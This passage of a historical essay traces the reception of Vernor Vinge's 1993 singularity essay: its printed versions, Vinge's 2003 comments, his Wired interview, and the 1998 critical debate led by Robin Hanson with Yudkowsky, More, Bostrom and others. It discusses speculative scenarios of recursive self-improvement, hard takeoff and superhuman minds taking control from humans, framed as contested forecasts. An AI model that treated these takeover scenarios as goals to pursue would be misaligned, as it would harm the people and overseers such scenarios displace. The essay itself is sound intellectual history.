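Later writers have confused the versions. One online bibliography lists Vinge's essay under *Whole Earth Review*, vol. 81, but gives it the NASA title and quotes the NASA wording. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* changes "Shortly after" to "Shortly thereafter" and gives the first heading, "What is the Singularity?", as the essay's title. A citation of the magazine is therefore poor evidence that the writer read the essay there.

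### Permission to copy

Vinge let people copy the essay without asking him. The notice in the magazine version allows anyone to reproduce it "for noncommercial purposes" if they copy the whole article, including the notice. The notice on his university page sets the same condition but permits verbatim copying, translation and distribution "in any medium", with no bar on commercial use. The opening page of the paper in the NASA proceedings has no such notice.

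Either notice encouraged further copying, because each copy included permission to make another. The requirement to copy the whole article also kept the doubts and qualifications with the forecast, at least for people who read past the abstract.

The date when copying began is much harder to establish. The header on Vinge's page refers readers to NASA's technical reports server for the proceedings and mentions the Winter 1993 magazine printing, so he wrote it after the magazine had accepted the article. By then he had been in touch with people online about the essay's contents, since his source list credits "the help of the net" for leads on Good's rule. But searches of the surviving archives have found no dated posting of the essay from 1993 to 1995, either on Usenet or on the Extropians list, an email list devoted to radical technological change. The earliest list message they returned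 is Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, from 28 November 1996. In it Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, tells an outsider that technologies for enhancing intelligence will be far more powerful than nanotechnology. Such ideas were familiar on the list by then, but the message does not show when the essay first appeared there.

The evidence is better from 1998, when Jan Kučera translated the essay into Czech. His version, *Singularita*, has the abstract and the noncommercial notice, as does an English web copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. So at least three forms of the text have been online: the magazine text with the noncommercial notice, the text with the abstract and the noncommercial notice, and the text with the abstract and the broader notice. The broader notice is probably later, since the noncommercial wording was already in use in December 1993.

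In 2001 KurzweilAI, the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, posted a copy. It survives as Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, and the phrase "I argue in this paper" identifies it as the NASA text. In its note about the author, the site describes the essay as being about superhuman *artificial* intelligence, omitting the routes through networks, interfaces and biology. More recently, the technology news site The Decoder reprinted the version on Vinge's page.

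In his list of nonfiction, Vinge says he has been told of Belorussian and Punjabi translations of the essay. The web addresses he gives for them belong to a web-hosting guide and a discount-code site, so the translations are weak evidence that the essay had readers in either language.

### Vinge's comments of 2003

*The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that Max More and Natasha Vita-More edited for Wiley in 2013, reprints the magazine text, although its footnote gives the NASA title. It includes comments Vinge added in 2003. This version again includes Asimov's laws and Good's rule, though Vinge still could not find where Good had published the rule. He writes that he still thinks his window of 2005 to 2030 is "reasonable".

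In 1993 Vinge thought the singularity would most plausibly fail because hardware stopped improving. Ten years later he thought the strongest argument against it was that people might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. His rule was that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubled at regular intervals, software would then improve by the same fixed amount each time, with no runaway. He offered no data for the rule, but it addresses software, the weakest part of his 1993 forecast.

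He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. The 1993 essay had compared the singularity to an avalanche that people might nudge at the start. Vinge now thought planning would be very hard in a hard takeoff and much more feasible in a soft one. The worst case he could imagine was an arms race between two states, with decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours.

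### The *Wired* interview

In the 1990s, people could also encounter the idea without reading the essay. Kevin Kelly interviewed Vinge for the technology magazine *Wired* in *Singular Visionary*. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database dates the interview to 1995, and the web address it records points to issue 3.06. Kelly had edited *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990 and wrote for the issue that Brand guest-edited. One of the "unthinkable futures" he listed in that issue was that computing power would stop doubling on schedule, much like Vinge's picture of a world without a singularity.

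Vinge told Kelly in the interview that his vision was "very narrow". If people ever make machines as smart as humans, he said, it is a small step to make smarter ones, and that is the end of the human era. This was more conditional than the interview's subtitle, according to which he believed machines were "about to rule the human race". His summary left out amplified humans, though in the essay he had thought them the easier route.

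When asked how far he would travel in time if he could come back, Vinge chose fifty years into the future, to 2045. He said that if his ideas were right, the singularity would have happened by then, and if they were wrong, people would probably know in detail why. That date is fifteen years after the end of his original window for the singularity, but it looks more like a safety margin than a new forecast, since he stood by the original dates in 2003.

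In the interview with Kelly, Vinge explained the name by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". This goes further than the essay, in which existing models fail but Vinge still thinks some guesses are better than others. He made some guesses in the interview too, comparing a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye still colours the water in a bathtub, and some blue is still visible in a swimming pool, but a mind that keeps growing until the end of time is like the Atlantic Ocean. Critics later in the decade took up the phrase "completely unknowable" but did not take up the dye comparison.

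## The first detailed criticism, 1996 to 1998

Two writers took Vinge's idea further before critics examined it closely. The first was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later said that reading Vinge's *True Names* showed him how he would spend the rest of his life. He wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996 and was still revising it five years later. In version 1.2.5, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what would happen once the computers whose speed kept doubling were themselves "doing the research".

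Yudkowsky answered with a short calculation. He supposed that computers as capable as people would arrive around 2035 and take two years to double their own speed. They would then work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. Vinge had only asserted that each generation of minds would create the next in less time. Yudkowsky gave a mechanism, along with an assumption that people could dispute, namely that every doubling takes the same amount of work. By 1998 he was calling the passage an illustration of positive feedback, and he conceded that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever.

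On 18 November 1996, Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed Yudkowsky's starting point on the Extropians list, answering "Not true" to the claim that computer power doubles every two years. He said that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that progress would come in jumps, with a long wait for nanotechnology once chip-making reached its limits.

The other writer, Damien Broderick, wrote a whole book about the idea, *The Spike* (1997). He chose the name because accelerating progress looks like a spike on a graph. In a 1998 comment, he reported estimated dates of around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. He took Vinge to mean "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", a much milder claim than "completely unknowable".

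### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson, an economist then working on health policy at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test anything, so he tried to hold a more focused one. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists the 34 people he invited to comment, including himself. Thirteen wrote comments of up to 1,500 words, and Vinge replied to each. Hanson scheduled an open debate to follow on the Extropians list from 6 to 19 September. The web magazine Extropy Online published the comments and replies with a selection of posts from the debate. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted eight of the comments under Hanson's title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

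Good, Moravec, Drexler, Dyson and Stent, whose ideas Vinge had used in the essay, were all invited to comment, but none did. Neither did the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Many of those who did comment were already keen on radical technology, and Vinge noticed the effect. In his experience, people usually doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind, but these critics mostly did not dispute that and objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The discussion therefore tested the later steps in his argument much harder than the first, that such a machine could be built.

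### Whether smarter designers make faster progress

Hanson reduced Vinge's case to two claims. The first was that smarter entities produce even smarter ones faster. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and assume that each redesign is equally hard. Its intelligence would then reach infinity in a finite time. But if engineers make the easiest improvements first, later ones will be harder.

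Hanson didn't say how much harder each task gets, and the outcome depends heavily on that. Suppose the first 1% gain takes a week, and each gain makes the engineer work 1% faster. After *n* gains, it works 1.01ⁿ times as fast. If each task is harder than the last by a fraction *g*, the next gain takes ((1 + *g*)/1.01)ⁿ weeks.

| Extra difficulty per step (*g*) | First doubling of ability | Second doubling | Pattern |
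|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 weeks | 25 weeks | An endless series of gains fits into 101 weeks |
| 1% | 70 weeks | 70 weeks | Exponential growth at a steady rate |
| 2% | 100 weeks | 200 weeks | Roughly linear growth |

The 101 weeks in the first row is the sum of the series 1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² and so on. Two percentage points of extra difficulty are enough to turn that runaway growth into a steady climb. Neither Good nor Vinge had estimated the extra difficulty, and Hanson had only indirect evidence about it. He wrote that schools teach the most valuable things first, and that the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because their design tasks had also become harder.

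The engineers are his best example, since they were using computers to design better computers. They fit the middle row because difficulty and ability rose together, and chips kept improving exponentially but the doubling time did not shorten. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made much the same point on the list. He wrote that each chip helps people design the next one, but he saw no reason for the result to be explosive rather than just exponential.

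Hanson complained on the list that Vinge's answer on speed merely rephrased the essay's analogy between faster simulation and evolution. He read the analogy as a claim that progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to a century earlier, while human brains ran at the same speed. Since then, he argued, computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

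Hal Finney, also on the list, replied that there might be a threshold. He said computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, but might do most of it within a few decades. This is a fair answer to Hanson's second problem, though it can't be tested until then. Hanson granted that total computing power might be what counts, but said this would still mean a doubling perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

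Vinge came closer to Hanson's worry in his reply to Max More. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity never happened, and offered his half-joking rule that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. He would bet on that rule if people went on building large systems by conventional software engineering. But he thought the singularity was likely if the most powerful systems began to come from "non-deterministic, biological approaches", and that ten or fifteen years might be enough to tell. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, took over much of AI from about 2012, roughly within the period he gave.

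Whether computer chess is a case of Vinge's rule depends on whether one counts rating points or the odds of winning. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted more than thirty years of ratings and found an almost straight line, although computing power and the algorithms had both improved exponentially. Measured in rating points, the returns diminished. But ratings are logarithmic, and every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent.

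The pace of AI research would be a more direct test. If AI tools sped up that research, it would count against Hanson's view, at least in that field, that harder tasks use up the gains from better tools. It would not establish Vinge's runaway, because the pace might double once and then level off. It also would not show faster growth in the wider economy, where Hanson looked for the effect.

### Institutions and physical work

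More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted the two steps after it. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not produced anything smarter. He argued that a faster mind would not do so either unless it had better ideas about intelligence.

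The second step was that everything would then change within days or weeks, an idea that More thought came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, would have to wait for the results of experiments, and would mostly work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity gains had begun to appear only in the previous few years, as companies redesigned their processes. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

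The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point in mathematical terms, saying that adding a resistive term can remove any singularity and that in practice there always is such a term. He thought the people who went beyond everyone else's view would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge disagreed only with this last point, finding it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Much of More's case also depends on how long "soon" is, and Vinge gave no estimate. He referred More back to the evolutionary analogy on the speed of the change, and added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

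In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) made a more serious attempt to answer More's first doubt, which he called "the best objection raised". He described a program that improves its own code. As it becomes more intelligent, it can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. The process sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large, but stalls if the gains shrink too fast.

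Yudkowsky admitted that a program that can rewrite itself might stall at exactly the human level. He reasoned that all humans are about equally intelligent, which could mean that there is a general bottleneck at that level. He thought this unlikely because people do not wire their own brains, so their failure to become smarter is little evidence about such a program. This is a good answer to More's remark about cognitive scientists, but it doesn't settle how quickly further improvement gets harder. Yudkowsky seems to have known this, since he said several times that More could be right.

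### Whether the future would be unknowable

Several critics argued against Vinge's *Wired* interview as much as his essay. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, opened his comment with the interview's line that things are "completely unknowable" after the singularity. Hanson attacked the same phrase along with "opaque wall", which comes from the essay. The 2013 reprint credits both phrases to the essay, which makes the essay's claim look stronger than it was. More, by contrast, quoted the essay at length and responded to its claims.

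The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people had been conflating. He used "Verticality" to mean that technology develops extremely fast, "Superintelligence" that people create a superhuman artificial mind, and "Unpredictability" that nobody can predict anything beyond a certain point, except perhaps what follows from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom accepted that Vinge might be right about the first two, but thought the third created "a mental block". If people could know nothing about the later world, they would have no reason to try to steer towards a good one, because they could not tell what their actions would lead to.

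He also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Its makers could influence its values, and its advanced technology would let it shape the world according to those values, so one might forecast the future by asking what the makers would want. He said there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He did not defend his view that it would take "a serious mistake" to give a machine values that nobody intended, though the whole forecast depends on it.

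Hanson next disputed the comparison in which posthumans are to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have language and a growing science of minds, so someone could explain a mind stranger than their own to them even if they couldn't have invented it. Groups also understand things that no single member does. On the list, Finney added that even insects predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. For example, butterflies avoid people, and lice and cockroaches have lived off them successfully.

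Hanson believed, with some grounds, that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking. That July, he had accused two list members, Dan Clemmensen and Leitl, of rejecting any inquiry into what came after the singularity. But Clemmensen (1998) replied that he had enjoyed Hanson's paper on the subject, and that its assumptions about what a superintelligence would want were "reasonable but unsupported". This is an ordinary criticism of a model, which suggests that Clemmensen, at least, had not stopped thinking about the question.

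Nielsen first questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over everything people care about. "Feynman never ran for President", he wrote, and humans and bacteria can each claim to be the dominant species. He then argued that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew that Clinton would beat Dole, but people could say that it was very likely. In the same way, we can rule out some futures now. Relativity almost certainly forbids signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists noticed the limit on copying only in 1982, although quantum mechanics dated from the 1920s.

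His example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous circuit given only in compressed form. He said that no machine could solve it efficiently, not even a quantum computer. This was a little overstated, because the proof covered only ordinary computers, and the result for quantum ones still depended on an assumption that most experts believed. Nielsen admitted that such limits were "arguably not so interesting", and he was not sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics. His argument therefore refutes the idea that the future is "completely unknowable", but it does little to counter the essay's actual claim that our present models of human affairs would stop working.

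Vinge conceded a good deal. He agreed that Nielsen had found counterexamples to his earlier suggestion that, after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the strong claim, though his intuition still favoured it. He also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a human's, and its power would lie in vast unconscious processing, so it would seem like a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". He now defended the claim that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson had asked him to rebuke the fans who discouraged speculation. Vinge did not, but he said that if the transition was slow, thinking about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

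### Old hopes and the meaning of the word

Brin placed the singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence. People had sought it through prayer and moral discipline, and in the last century through Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He thought such hopes often came with contempt for a society that is unkind to bright people. He wanted readers to remember this history when they encountered the idea of the singularity.

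The history is a good reason for caution, but it can't show that Vinge was wrong, and Brin did not think he was. Brin believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". With weapons of mass destruction spreading, he argued, humanity would either become much wiser, destroy itself or retreat into a traditional society. This argument relies on the kind of hope he had warned about. Vinge suspected that he himself had entered the field hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He also found self-destruction quite plausible, and thought it explained the absence of visible alien civilisations better than the singularity did.

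In his comment, Broderick summarised Anders Sandberg's three meanings of "singularity". In the "Transcension", people change into something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is when the S-shaped curve of progress begins to flatten. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is the date after which the world becomes too strange to foresee. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because it made people feel helpless and ended discussion, as "It is the Will of God" does for believers.

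Vinge said that the Wall was part of what he had meant, and that he had never claimed anything would become infinite. Peter McCluskey complained that the mathematical word "singularity" encouraged that reading, and suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion but worried about its religious associations, and he kept "singularity". He told the list that another alternative, "horizon", sounded too much like the technological changes people had coped with before.

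Sandberg's own comment was about whether new technology would let one small group pull ahead of everyone else. He doubted it, because knowledge spreads through trade and publication, and rivals would be working on the same things. Even with nuclear weapons, the United States had not been able to control who else developed them. Vinge replied that geography might matter less in future, and that a "third world" might be scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block.

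### How the debate ended

When Hanson opened the list debate, he asked people to make their claims clear before arguing about them, but participants kept bringing in their own versions of the singularity. Vinge, who had warned that his university work might keep him brief, posted little. By 11 September Hanson was saying he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky offered to supply the analysis himself, since Vinge was busy. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's.

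Vinge then restated his position that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He ranked a very fast takeoff from networks of many small processors as the most likely outcome. The next most likely was that there would be no singularity because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. He ranked intelligence amplification joint third, although in 1993 he had thought it a much easier route than pure AI.

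On 16 September Hanson wrote, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept to examine, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson said Vinge had strong opinions about when and how fast this would happen but would not elaborate on them or defend them. This criticism is fair to the two points, which leave out the runaway, the calendar dates and the end of the human era, but less fair to the essay, where Vinge had committed himself to all three. Hanson and Yudkowsky went on arguing about how quickly an AI could improve itself, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published a later part of their debate as a book.
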